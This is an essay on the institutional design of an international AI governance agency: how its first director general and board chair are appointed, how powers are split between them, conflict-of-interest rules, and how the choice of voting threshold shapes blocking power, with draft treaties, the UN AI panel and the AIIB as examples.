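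This gives the other signatories a reason to ratify quickly. Besides electing a Chairperson, the states at the first plenary session can write the rules of procedure, set the scale of annual contributions and approve applications from states that did not sign. They can also decide which outsiders may observe, and accept money from companies and individuals if it does not distort the organisation's purposes. Members that join later can reopen these decisions, but they will need two-thirds of the votes.

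Some governments want to host an office. At the launch, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host WAICO's regional office for Central Asia, according to Caixin Global. Bonn and Vienna secured similar offices when IRENA was founded. A country has more to bargain with if it asks before the Council has chosen a head, because it can offer its vote in return.

A cautious government may prefer to see who gets the top post before it ratifies. If many signatories wait, the three or four that ratify will make the choice, and the others may dislike it. Magliveras points out that the low threshold guarantees an early start but leaves WAICO's future in doubt if membership fails to grow. A state that regrets joining can leave, but it must give at least a year's notice and pay what it owes.

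### A caretaker, an interim candidate or a delay

Founders who don't want three or four states to choose the first leader can appoint a caretaker and bar that person from the permanent post. Governments will accept someone for one year whom they would resist for four, and a caretaker who can't run has no reason to seek votes by hiring friends of the governments that will choose the permanent leader. The bar also means that no candidate runs as the incumbent. The founders could agree quickly if they picked a retired official with no further ambitions.

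Barring a caretaker from the permanent post has drawbacks. Few people at the height of their careers will leave a secure job for a post that is certain to end, and governments may ignore a head who is about to go. A caretaker also cannot promise senior recruits much, which matters because the first staff may shape the organisation more than its first head does. This would be a serious weakness for an AI agency, which would be competing with frontier developers for the same people. And unless the treaty includes the ban, the first board can waive it for a caretaker it likes.

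If the interim head may stand for the permanent job, the interim post will attract better people and the members can watch a candidate at work before they commit. Past appointments offer only mixed support for the usual worry that the interim head will have an unfair advantage. Amin won the permanent job at IRENA, and Julian Huxley won it at UNESCO after running the preparatory commission. But Harold Butler, who had organised the ILO's first conference, lost to Albert Thomas, and Cornel Feruta lost the 2019 IAEA contest while he was acting head. Four cases prove little, especially as the IAEA was already more than sixty years old, but they suggest that governments are willing to turn down an interim head.

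An interim head who is also a candidate can still do harm by handing out staff posts to win support. Founders could reduce the temptation by limiting early contracts to a year or two, so that the permanent director general can choose whether to renew them. They could also have the board chair, or someone else without a stake in the result, run the selection.

The third choice is to delay the regular appointment until the organisation reaches a certain size. IRENA did something like this by requiring 25 ratifications, compared with WAICO's three. A larger electorate gives the first director general a better claim to speak for the members, and the delay gives states that ratify slowly for constitutional reasons a chance to take part.

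But a threshold gives power to the states that have not yet joined. If an agency needs 25 members and has 24, the next government can ask for large concessions. Requiring particular states to join is riskier still. The treaty banning nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 and requires ratification by 44 named countries. Several have never ratified it, so it is not in force, and a preparatory commission under a series of executive secretaries has had to build and run its monitoring network. The network works, so a temporary body can evidently do serious technical work for decades. But the commission cannot order on-site inspections, because that power depends on the treaty being in force. An AI agency that required American and Chinese ratification could get stuck in the same way.

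Founders can set separate thresholds for the treaty to take effect and for the regular appointment. The treaty could take effect with a handful of members, so that an interim head could start work at once. The regular appointment would wait until half the signatories had ratified or eighteen months had passed, whichever came first. The deadline would stop a late joiner from holding up the appointment to win concessions. WAICO has 38 signatories, so half would be 19. Its Council could still adopt such a rule at its first session, if its first members were willing to give up the chance to choose alone.

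## Dividing authority between the director general and the board chair

Founders must also decide what the director general and the board chair can each do alone. If the treaty is vague about this, the first director general and chair will work it out between themselves, probably during a dispute. Several researchers and campaigners have drafted charters for an AI agency, and the drafts divide authority in very different ways.

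### Four draft charters

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligent AI with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The book's website offers *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would ban the largest training runs and create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) to enforce the ban. All member states would meet in a conference at least once a year. An Executive Council of 15 would supervise the agency, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for states that the conference elects. The Council would elect its own chair and vice chair. It would appoint the director general by a two-thirds majority.

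Appointing or dismissing a director general takes a two-thirds majority, or ten of the 15 votes, and the elected members hold ten seats. They could therefore appoint or dismiss one even if the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France all voted against. Those five could not block the vote by staying away, because the quorum is also ten. It is hard to imagine the United States or China ratifying this arrangement.

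Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute avoid the problem in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by starting with a council of two, the United States and China, which could admit others later. Much of their text matches the ISIA draft, but their council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical staff's decisions. They compare the council to the IAEA's Board, which oversees nuclear inspections, but the comparison is weak because that board has 35 members and none of them has a veto. Their article on the council does not mention a chair, which a council of two would hardly need.

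The chair matters much more in Christoph (2024), *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, a proposal for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) The chapter on IAIGO's structure describes an assembly, an Executive Council, a scientific board and an ethics commission, but no director general. Company leaders sit on the Council alongside governments, and the leadership of each body alternates among regions and "stakeholder groups". Taken literally, these rules would allow an AI company's representative to chair the council that polices AI companies.

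*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in Canada, proposes a general treaty followed by separate protocols on particular problems. A safety protocol would divide the work among a political council, a scientific commission, an agency that sets and monitors standards, a joint laboratory and an adjudicator.

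| Power | ISIA | US–China council | IAIGO | CIGI safety protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting the budget | Conference, on the Council's recommendation | Council | Assembly and Council | No provision |
| Opening an inspection of a suspected site | Council, by majority | Council, by consensus | Inspectors make scheduled and surprise visits | Agency monitors compliance |
| Finding a breach | Council, by majority | Council, by consensus | Council enforces; an independent panel hears appeals | Adjudicator gives findings to the council |
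| Publishing findings | Director general | Director general, subject to veto | Violators must disclose significant breaches | No provision |
| Emergency action | Director general, for 30 days | Director general, for 30 days, subject to veto | Chair and at least two deputies | No provision |

### Which powers belong to whom

Hiring is the easiest power to assign, and it should go to the director general. The agency's members can hardly hold the director general responsible for staff someone else chose, and a chair would be hiring while working for a government. There is a case for having the board confirm appointments to a few senior posts, such as head of inspections, because governments will fight over those anyway. But if the board vetted every appointment, it would probably share out the jobs among its members.

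ISIA's director general can create and disband technical divisions. But every member state sends a representative to the division that decides which AI research to ban, so the director general would be only nominally in charge of it.

The director general knows what the work costs and is therefore the natural person to propose the budget. The members should adopt it because they pay for it. The chair can help broker a compromise. However, a government under investigation may try to cut the inspectors' funding. Because ISIA's Council sends its own recommendation to the conference, the other members might never see what the director general requested. Founders could require the Council to pass on the original figures with its objections.

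Deciding who should see confidential information is more difficult. Inspectors may see a developer's training code or learn how to get around its model's safeguards, and rival governments would want both. A chair who still works for a foreign ministry should not see the raw material, but a board cannot properly judge evidence it hasn't seen. ISIA's inspectors give the Council "only what information is pertinent to the treaty", so the Council would have to trust them and the director general. In the US–China version, the technical body must give both governments everything it knows. The two governments would not need to trust the director general's summaries, but any third country that let inspectors in would know that its secrets were going to both of them.

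The main reason to let the director general open an inspection is speed. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the IAEA may start a special inspection when it lacks the information it needs to fulfil its responsibilities. Scher and colleagues mention that the IAEA demanded one in North Korea after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused, and from then on the director general needed the Board, because the pressure on North Korea had to come from other governments.

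Founders can let an inspection go ahead unless the board votes to stop it, which is a middle course between a director general acting alone and a board that must approve every inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection that a member requests goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. On a council of 15, that would take 12 votes. Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the convention's but left out this rule, its most useful feature. Their draft for ISIA requires a majority of the Council to approve an inspection, so eight of the 15 members can stop one by voting no or staying away.

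Declaring a breach should be the board's job, since penalties may follow and the director general will need the accused government's cooperation on the next visit. The IAEA's Statute separates the two tasks fairly well. Inspectors report a violation to the director general, who must pass the report to the Board, and the Board decides whether there was a breach. This duty matters because a director general with a choice would come under pressure to withhold the report. A two-member council that acts by consensus cannot declare a breach when one member is the accused. CIGI's adjudicator would at least put an outside opinion on the record before the politicians voted.

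A director general most needs some independence in deciding what to publish, because a board will be tempted to bury findings that embarrass its members. ISIA's director general can release details if they judge that doing so "may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction". That test is too strict for most findings. If a model could help criminals shut down a power grid, people would need to know, but the director general could not credibly claim that the finding bore on human extinction. A lower bar would be better, with publication delayed by a few days so that the developer could fix the flaw first.

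In a crisis, the director general can explain what the evidence shows, while the chair can get ministers on the phone and announce what the members have agreed. The public will notice this distinction only if both stick to it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a plan for a US-led project, gives the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the project's data centres, so the most urgent decision does not depend on either post. A leader could use a switch without calling a meeting, but a government could also threaten to use it to get its way on something else.

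### What the drafts leave out about the first appointment

Under the treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, ISIA would need a director general and trained staff almost at once. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, members must move their large clusters of AI chips into declared facilities, and ISIA must monitor the move, inspecting where necessary. But the Council appoints the director general, and the Council is incomplete until the conference meets and elects ten Council members. The draft does not provide for an interim head or a preparatory commission, and it has no article on how many states must ratify the treaty before it takes effect.

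The first election would also be awkward because five of the ten elected members would have to accept a one-year term, and the draft has no rule for choosing which five. The shorter terms are needed because members serve for two years and half the seats come up every year. Annex A would settle how the regions share the ten seats, but nobody has published it.

A council of two has no election problem, but under the consensus rule either member can reject a proposed candidate and leave the post empty. IAIGO's alternation among regions and stakeholder groups would settle who follows the first chair, but not who the first chair is. CIGI's framework convention leaves new institutions to later protocols so that states can sign it sooner. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) similarly leaves the enforcement agency to later negotiations. Deferring institutions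 is reasonable for a first treaty, but CIGI's safety protocol could then require five bodies to find leaders at about the same time. That might make a bargain easier, since more governments could get a leadership post.

Forethought's draft names no director or chair. Choosing a leader is not on its list of major decisions that need a two-thirds majority, so the United States, which would hold 52% of the votes, could probably fill the top post by itself.

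### What kind of chair

A diplomat who chairs the board for a year, as at the IAEA, costs the agency very little and already knows the other delegations. But a year is a short time to learn to follow an argument about model evaluations, and the chair's own government may be disputing the result. A new agency could adopt a stricter rule than the IAEA's, under which a vice chair from another region takes over whenever the agency investigates the chair's country.

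An independent, full-time chair would leave government service. The European Union made a change like this in 2009, when a full-time president of the European Council replaced the national leaders who had taken six-month turns. A full-time chair has more time to learn the subject and less reason to please a government at home. But the organisation then has two senior figures who both expect to speak for it. When the president of the Council and the president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, visited Ankara together in 2021, there was only one seat next to the Turkish president's, and the quarrel over who should have had it lasted for weeks. An agency with a little-known director general would do better to avoid this kind of rivalry in its first few years.

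Two co-chairs from different blocs may be acceptable to governments that would refuse either one alone. The UN's scientific panel on AI has two co-chairs, though it writes assessments and doesn't have to order inspections. Christoph suggests a similar arrangement below the top level, in which the United States and China might jointly lead the organisation's verification work.

Whether co-chairs help depends on which decisions need both of them. If both must agree before the board can meet, either bloc can prevent a meeting. But if either one can call a meeting or put a finding on the agenda, and both must agree to remove a finding, then findings are harder to suppress than under a single chair.

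### A director general and a chair from rival blocs

Governments can also split the two posts between rival sides, as they may have done at the IAEA in 1957 with an American director general and a Czechoslovak chair. For an AI agency, the obvious pair would be an American and a Chinese official, or people from countries close to each. Each side would then have someone inside the agency who would hear about problems early.

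A trade that gives one bloc the director general and another the chair is unequal if the chair's term ends years before the director general's. Governments could promise that later chairs will come from the same bloc, but other regions would then lose their turns. The voting rule also affects the value of the trade. In Forethought's project, a chair from any country other than the United States could organise the discussion, but American votes would decide most questions.

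Pairing the two appointments also encourages everybody to treat the officials as national representatives. Albert Thomas earned trust at the International Labour Organization partly by opposing his own government in court. A director general chosen as part of a bargain between blocs would find that harder to do, and might earn less trust by doing it.

The director general and the chair can deadlock only over decisions that need both of them, so the founders should require joint approval for very few decisions. If an inspection required both signatures, each bloc could block it through its own official, and no government would have to vote against it in public. It would be safer to let the director general open a case alone, require the chair to put it to the board within a day or two, and leave the decision to the board. The board may still deadlock. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international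 law, attributes frequent deadlock at the IAEA to its members' differing interests, which pairing the top posts would not change.

An agency that started without the United States and China could not at first split the two posts between them, but it might split them between a rich country and a poor one. In *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, Bayer (2026) wants the European Union to lead the founding of such a body. If it did, and the director general were European, a chair from outside Europe would be almost essential.

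### A dangerous model in a powerful member state

Suppose an American company has trained a new model within ISIA's limits. ISIA's staff test it, as the treaty allows, and find it far better than anyone expected at designing more capable models. The company disputes the result, and the American government backs the company.

The director general is likely to hear of the finding first. If the company is still training the model, the agency can order it to pause. If the training has finished, it is unclear whether anyone can make the company withdraw the model, because the power to pause covers only training runs and the Council can impose penalties only for a violation. But the director general can immediately lower the limit on new training runs, which would stop other companies from legally building something similar. The finding probably also meets the extinction test for publication.

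The lower limit lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Members have 24 hours to reach a consensus. If they don't, a majority of those voting decides. The United States has one vote and no veto, so if all 15 members vote, it needs seven others to defeat the lower limit.

Its best hope may be the chair. The draft does not specify who calls Council meetings. If the chair does, a sympathetic chair could let the 30 days run out without holding a vote. The vice chair can also preside, but that helps only if the vice chair can call the meeting too.

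Other members might suspect that the company had a second, undeclared project. An inspection would need eight votes, after which the United States would have 24 hours to open the site. But the inspected country also has to approve the inspectors. ISIA is supposed to agree on lists of inspectors with its members in advance, but a new agency may not have finished them. Without an agreed list, the American government could reject one inspector after another while the company removed the evidence.

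The US–China version would let the American government veto the new limit and refuse the inspection, but not withhold the test result from China, because the technical body has to share everything with both governments. The treaty also lets any member take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. An American veto would stop the agency from acting and might lead China to consider such actions sooner.

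Christoph's organisation would handle the case without a director general. Auditors would report the problem, and a team from the scientific board, on call day and night, would advise on it. The Council's chair and at least two deputy chairs could then order the model shut down immediately and restrict access to computing power, and the full Council would review their decision within 48 hours. This procedure is faster than ISIA's and clearly covers a finished model. But the people giving the order would represent governments or companies. If the chair were American, or worked for one of the company's competitors, somebody would call the decision biased whatever it was.

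IAIGO's emergency rules are also inconsistent. On the same page, the proposal lets two-thirds of the available Council members adopt emergency measures, with a review by the full Council within seven days instead of 48 hours. If either rule is enough on its own, the other members can bypass an American chair who refuses to act. If a measure has to satisfy both, the chair has a veto, and governments would want to know that before they elected a chair.

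## Defining the job and finding candidates

The powers that a treaty gives the director general largely determine who can do the job. A director general who can open a laboratory inspection without anyone else's approval has to understand what the inspectors find, while one who arranges training courses for developing countries doesn't need that knowledge. Founders should therefore settle the powers first and then write the job description, before any government has named a candidate. If they write it later, people will suspect that it was written for a particular candidate.

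### Diplomats, scientists and regulators

The IAEA's last two directors general, Yukiya Amano and Rafael Grossi, were both ambassadors when they ran for the job. Diplomats know how to find out what a government will accept, and rival states are used to dealing with them. But Amano and Grossi inherited an experienced inspectorate and could rely on its technical judgement. The first head of an AI agency won't have that support. If a developer disputes a test result in the first few months, a diplomat will have to decide whom to believe, and the advisers may be on loan from a government or have just left a rival developer.

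A scientist can understand test results and may find it easier to work across political divides. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, pointed out in UN News' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026) that scientists from across the world worked together even during the Cold War. But governments can still disagree about which part of the world the scientist should come from. The Soviet Union opposed Sigvard Eklund because it wanted a director general from outside the West.

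AI scientists also disagree publicly about how dangerous AI is, and many of the famous ones have taken a side. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticized the UN's new panel of AI experts for putting catastrophic risk first without explaining why. They did not doubt anyone's integrity, but noted that the emphasis matched the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. A director general known as a pessimist about AI would face the same complaint when the agency carried out an inspection, as would a known optimist when it decided against one.

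Few scientists have managed anything as large as an agency. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that most of the panel's experts are unfamiliar with the UN's politics and procedure. The panel can still function because UN staff support it, but a new agency's first director general has to hire the staff.

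Someone who has run a national medicines or aviation regulator has already done much of this work. They have managed a large technical staff and judged products on evidence from the companies that want to sell them. An AI agency would also rely on company evidence, because developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Regulators are least prepared to deal with rival states. They are used to answering to one government and relying on its laws, while the head of an international agency answers to many governments and has no national laws to rely on. A company executive may know from the inside how a frontier developer works, but is likely to have shares in one and friends there.

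For an agency that inspects laboratories, the best director general is probably a regulator who knows enough science to argue with the testers. The chair will usually be a diplomat and can do much of the persuading, while a scientist can serve as deputy. An agency that mainly offers training and technology, as WAICO plans to, could do very well with a diplomat as director general.

### Nomination by governments or an open call

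At the IAEA, only governments can nominate candidates. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a development bank in Beijing, has a similar rule. Its *Rules for the Election of the President* (2019) allow each member's governor, usually a finance minister, to nominate one person within 30 days. The nomination must include a CV and a statement of the candidate's vision for the next five years. If there are more than three candidates, the governors vote to cut the list to three, and they interview the finalists in private.

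When governments nominate candidates, each candidate starts with the support of at least one government, and somebody has probably checked their past. Nomination also excludes people no government wants to sponsor, including good candidates who have annoyed their own government. A government may be free to nominate a foreigner, as at the IAEA, but it has little reason to use its influence to support one.

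An open call lets anyone apply, which may bring in better and more varied candidates, but a new agency has no neutral staff to screen them. If the interim secretariat did the screening, it would be choosing its own boss. Some of the best people would also refuse to apply if their names might leak. A serving regulator who applied and lost could find it awkward to go back to work. The AIIB keeps nominations confidential until the nomination period closes, which helps a little.

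### The UN's scientific panel

The UN has recently tried an open call on a large scale. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, whose members review existing research and publish an annual report but cannot make or enforce rules. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) asked the secretary-general to publish criteria, invite applications and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. He had to balance expertise, disciplines, regions and gender, and give "due consideration" to government nominees. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve.

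According to Oweke, developing countries had wanted more involvement in nominating the experts, while rich countries had fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The phrase "due consideration" is vague enough for both sides to have accepted it.

The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* (2025), which ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025, asked for an application form and a CV of at most three pages for an unpaid post. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) warned that scientists in poorer countries, already short of resources, might find it hard to take part. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, or about 65 for each place, according to the UN's *FAQ*. But applying is much less demanding than serving for three years, so the number of applicants does not fully resolve that concern.

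Three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which Gill leads. The secretary-general, António Guterres, then recommended 19 women and 21 men. The UN's *Panel Members* lists them under 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. The limit on nationality is weaker than it looks because six members besides the two Americans hold posts at American universities, including the members listed under Iran, Latvia and Senegal.

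The General Assembly voted on the list on 12 February 2026, about a week after it became public. The United States had asked for a recorded vote. The list passed by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, mainly objected to the UN working on AI governance at all, and better candidates would not have changed that. But she also complained of the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the panel, as AP (2026) reported. That complaint had some merit, because although the UN published its criteria and the number of applicants, it did not explain in its account of the selection how the reviewers got from 2,600 names to 40.

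Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. According to the meeting record, UN (2026), Ukraine's representative said that Neznamov has close links with Russian institutions, "including managing a leading State-owned bank". According to the panel's list, he has a smaller job at the bank, Sberbank, as managing director for human-centric AI. The Assembly voted on the 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject Neznamov without withholding its vote from the other 39. Founders who appoint a director general and several deputies as a package will create the same problem.

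The resolution let the panel's members elect two co-chairs from among themselves, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and gave governments no vote. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines. An agency's governing board would never let its scientists choose the person who controls the agenda, but it could still decide how to balance the agency's top two posts between developed and developing countries before anyone knows who wants them.

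The process took just over six months from the resolution to the choice of the co-chairs, which is quick for the UN. It worked partly because 40 places can satisfy many governments, whereas an agency has only one director general.

A new agency could combine the two methods. Anyone could apply, and a small committee of outsiders would reduce the field to about ten. Each of the ten would then have a month to find three governments from different regions willing to sponsor them. Candidates would then have political support, and their own governments could not block them.

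### Shares, past jobs and future jobs

Four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies: Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. The General Assembly did not forbid this, but it required candidates to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their independence, and to keep doing so if appointed. It did not require anyone to publish these disclosures.

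In July, Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the panel's first report contained no declarations of interest. It listed the panel's funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each had given. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Publishing these details at the start would have been less embarrassing.

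Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel keeps such declarations confidential and has a committee review them. A director general's declaration should be public. The board should not be the only body that reviews it, because some board members will represent countries that are home to the companies it lists.

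Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it, and some bodies require more than disclosure. When the European Commission (2025) recruited a scientific panel to help enforce the EU's AI law, it required candidates to be independent of every AI provider when they applied and throughout their term. Their declarations had to cover financial stakes, intellectual property and the affiliations of close relatives, according to CADE's *EU seeks experts for new scientific panel to oversee AI Act implementation*.

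*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed a similar rule for the UN panel's main committee. The rule would have excluded current employees and well-paid consultants of governments and companies, including the four technology company employees, but accepted former employees. Companies would have had a separate advisory council.

An AI agency should also accept former employees of frontier developers, because few people understand how these companies work without having worked for one. But many of these candidates will own shares in their former employer. Anthropic's latest funding round valued it at $965 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s IPO filing means Salesforce’s early AI bet is about to become*, so a 0.01% stake would be worth about $96.5 million.

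The director general should have to sell any shares or options in AI companies before taking office. A director general who had once worked for Anthropic could leave Anthropic's cases to a deputy for a few years. But one who owned Anthropic shares would also profit from an order that stopped OpenAI's training, and so would have to step aside from nearly every important case. Putting the shares in a trust does not help if the owner knows what is in it. The sale may need oversight, because shares in a private company have no public price and the company may help to find the buyer.

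Jobs after office are harder to control, because the conflict starts while the director general is still in the post. Someone who hopes to join a developer's board next year has a reason to treat it leniently now. José Manuel Barroso, a former president of the European Commission, joined the bank Goldman Sachs in 2016, soon after his 18-month waiting period ended. The Commission later lengthened the period to three years for its presidents. Two years would probably be enough for an AI agency, because AI companies change so fast. The agency would have to pay a former director general for some of that time, or only rich people could afford to take the job.

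Most conflict-of-interest rules cover ties to companies but not to governments. A director general who hopes to become a minister at home, or to take another international post, needs the goodwill of governments whose laboratories the agency inspects. Grossi has been running for UN secretary-general while leading the IAEA, and the permanent members of the Security Council, all of which have nuclear weapons, can veto his candidacy. An AI agency could require a director general who runs for another post to take leave.

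### Why an advisory commission can be less strict

The AI for Good Global Commission has a co-chair whom a regulator could hardly accept. The ITU launched the commission in July 2026 with two co-chairs, President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission to expand access* (2026) lists 44 founding members. Of these, 27 come from companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and only eight from national governments.

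The AI for Good Global Commission brings leaders together and suggests "practical pathways", according to its *Strategic Overview*, but it has no power over anyone. In *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026), Axios doubted that such a mixed group could agree on concrete goals and suggested it might do best at bringing AI to the 2.2 billion people without internet access. Companies would have to do much of that work, so it makes sense to include them.

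The Next Web reported that Anthropic made up roughly two-thirds of Salesforce's strategic investments, and that Benioff expected to spend $300 million in 2026 on Anthropic's tokens, the units AI companies use to charge for their models' work. These ties matter little when Benioff is discussing internet access in Africa, but if he chaired a board that could order Anthropic to stop training a model, he would be ruling on his company's largest investment and one of its suppliers.

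Kagame, by contrast, could chair a governing board while serving as president, because the chair normally represents a government, but he could not be director general of an agency whose staff must not take orders from governments.

An AI agency may want a commission like this one alongside its board, because it will need the companies' knowledge. But if the commission later gains a say over inspections or limits on training, members who joined as advisers will be making decisions about their own businesses. The founders should put in writing at the start that giving the commission any new power requires new members.

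### A director general from the host state

The host state has a reasonable claim to supply the first director general. It often pays for the building and some of the early staff, and one of its officials will know whom to call about visas and security clearances. A leading AI power can offer access to its laboratories, which is more valuable. But other governments will suspect a director general from either country of favouring it, and UN agencies do tend to hire more professional staff from their leader's country.

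The AIIB has had a Chinese president since it opened in 2016. Jin Liqun served two five-year terms. In June 2025 the bank's governors elected Zou Jiayi, a former Chinese vice minister of finance, and she took over in January 2026.

The AIIB's president must come from a member in the bank's region, which could be India or Indonesia, but the voting rule lets China block any candidate. According to AIIB (2025), a winner needs the votes of two-thirds of the governors, and those governors must hold at least three-quarters of the total votes. China has 26.54% of the votes, and India has the second-largest share at 7.58% (PTI, *China's former Vice Finance Minister Zou Jiayi is AIIB's new President*, 2025). The other members together have 73.46%, less than the required three-quarters, so they cannot elect anyone China opposes. China also needs other members' votes to elect a president.

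The bank called its 2025 election open and merit-based. Any governor could nominate someone, and an outside auditor is supposed to observe the count. But the Maldives Ministry of Finance and Planning's *Minister of Finance and Planning Participates in AIIB Governors’ Special Session* (2025) refers to an interview with "the candidate", which suggests that Zou ran unopposed. Few governments would bother to nominate a rival whom China could veto. The governors adopted the election rules only in December 2019, near the end of Jin's first term, so the rules played no part in choosing the first president.

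Having a Chinese president did not keep most countries out of the AIIB, which had 110 approved members by 2025 and the top grade from the main rating agencies. The United States has also held the presidency of a bank it hosts, since every regular president of the World Bank in Washington has been American. A government that borrows from a bank gets its loan whoever the president is, so the AIIB is a fair guide to WAICO, which has its headquarters in Shanghai and offers members help. It is a poor guide to an agency with inspectors, because a government that admits them has to trust the person who will read their reports.

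An agency with inspectors should not choose a national of the host state or of a country with frontier developers for the first term. It would lose some excellent candidates, and the American and Chinese governments might both take offence. But it could still find experts, since the UN panel includes many foreign nationals who work at American universities. The excluded countries could supply deputies instead. The restriction could lapse after the first term, when governments can check the agency's record.

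### Sample selection criteria

Under the AIIB's rules, a candidate should have "impeccable integrity, as would be suitable for a high office in the nominating state". This largely leaves the nominating government to judge its own candidate. An AI agency should instead ask for evidence that other governments can check. The criteria below are for a director general with powers of inspection. The board should reject anyone who fails the criteria on financial interests, government ties or nationality, and use the rest to compare the other candidates.

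| Criterion | Evidence the candidate supplies |
|---|---|
| Can judge technical evidence | A written opinion on a disputed model test that the candidate has not seen before, followed by questions from two specialists |
| Can work with rival governments | Sponsorship by three governments from different regions, and a referee from a country that has opposed the candidate's own in a negotiation |
| Can build and run a staff | Budgets, staff numbers and audit reports from earlier posts, and references from people who worked under the candidate |
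| Has resisted pressure | A documented decision that went against the wishes of the candidate's government or employer |
| Has no financial interest in AI developers | A public declaration of shares, options, patents, consultancy fees and close relatives' interests, with a signed promise to sell before taking office |
| Is free of government ties | A list of government salaries and any right to return to a government job, with a promise to resign from that job and to take leave before running for another post |
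| Will not leave for a developer | A signed agreement not to work for or advise one for two years after leaving |
| Meets the nationality rule for the first term | Proof of every citizenship held |
| Has a workable plan | A public statement of the first year's budget, the first 20 posts to fill and the first inspections to prepare |

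## Choosing the voting rule and breaking a deadlock

When several candidates meet the selection criteria, the voting rule determines how many governments it takes to block one of them, which also affects whom governments nominate. If a third of the board can block, the safest nominee is someone few governments oppose, whereas a bloc that needs only a simple majority can nominate its first choice and look for a few extra votes.

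### Five voting rules

| Rule | Who can block | How long a contest may last | Support the winner brings to office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Half of those voting | A ballot or two once only two candidates remain | Possibly just over half |
| Two-thirds majority | Just over a third of those voting | Months, if neither side gives way | At least twice as many votes for as against |
| Weighted majority | Any group with enough votes, perhaps a few large members | Depends on the threshold | Most of the money or power, but possibly few governments |
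| Consensus | Any member | Until the last objector gives up | No open opponents |
| Great-power veto | Any member with a veto, or enough of the others | Until every veto holder gives way | At least the tolerance of every great power |

A demanding voting rule makes the most sense for an agency with inspectors, because they need the cooperation of the governments they visit, and a government that voted against the director general has an excuse not to cooperate. But a demanding rule also makes it easier for governments to block a candidate in order to win unrelated concessions. A government that doesn't much mind who wins can hold out until it is offered a senior post, for example.

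Consensus can also hide how many governments opposed the winner, as happens in the IEA's closed meetings. A director general who wins by 18 votes to 17 at least knows how many governments to win over.

### A board with 35 seats

Suppose an AI agency has a board of 35 members, like the IAEA's. Fourteen belong to one bloc, 12 to a rival bloc, and nine are unaligned. Each bloc has its own candidate and votes together, and nobody abstains.

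| Votes needed | Votes to block | Blocs that can block alone | Unaligned votes the larger bloc needs | Unaligned votes the smaller bloc needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (simple majority) | 18 | Neither | 4 | 6 |
| 21 (60%) | 15 | Neither | 7 | 9 |
| 22 | 14 | The larger | 8 | 10 (impossible) |
| 24 (two-thirds) | 12 | Both | 10 (impossible) | 12 (impossible) |

Under a two-thirds rule, the larger bloc and all nine unaligned members together have 23 votes, one too few to win. The smaller bloc and the unaligned members have only 21. A candidate therefore needs the support of both blocs, whose combined 26 votes are enough without any unaligned members. This leaves the unaligned members with no influence on this board, although a two-thirds rule seems to protect neutral states.

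Under a simple majority rule, the nine unaligned members choose the winner. The larger bloc needs only four of them and the smaller bloc needs six, so both candidates will spend the campaign courting them. The losing bloc may get nothing. If it includes a country with frontier developers, the agency will start work with a director general whom that country opposed.

A threshold of 21 is the highest at which neither bloc can block alone. At 22 or 23, only the larger bloc can. Negotiators who choose a number between a half and two-thirds as a compromise may not realize that raising it by one vote can give one side a veto.

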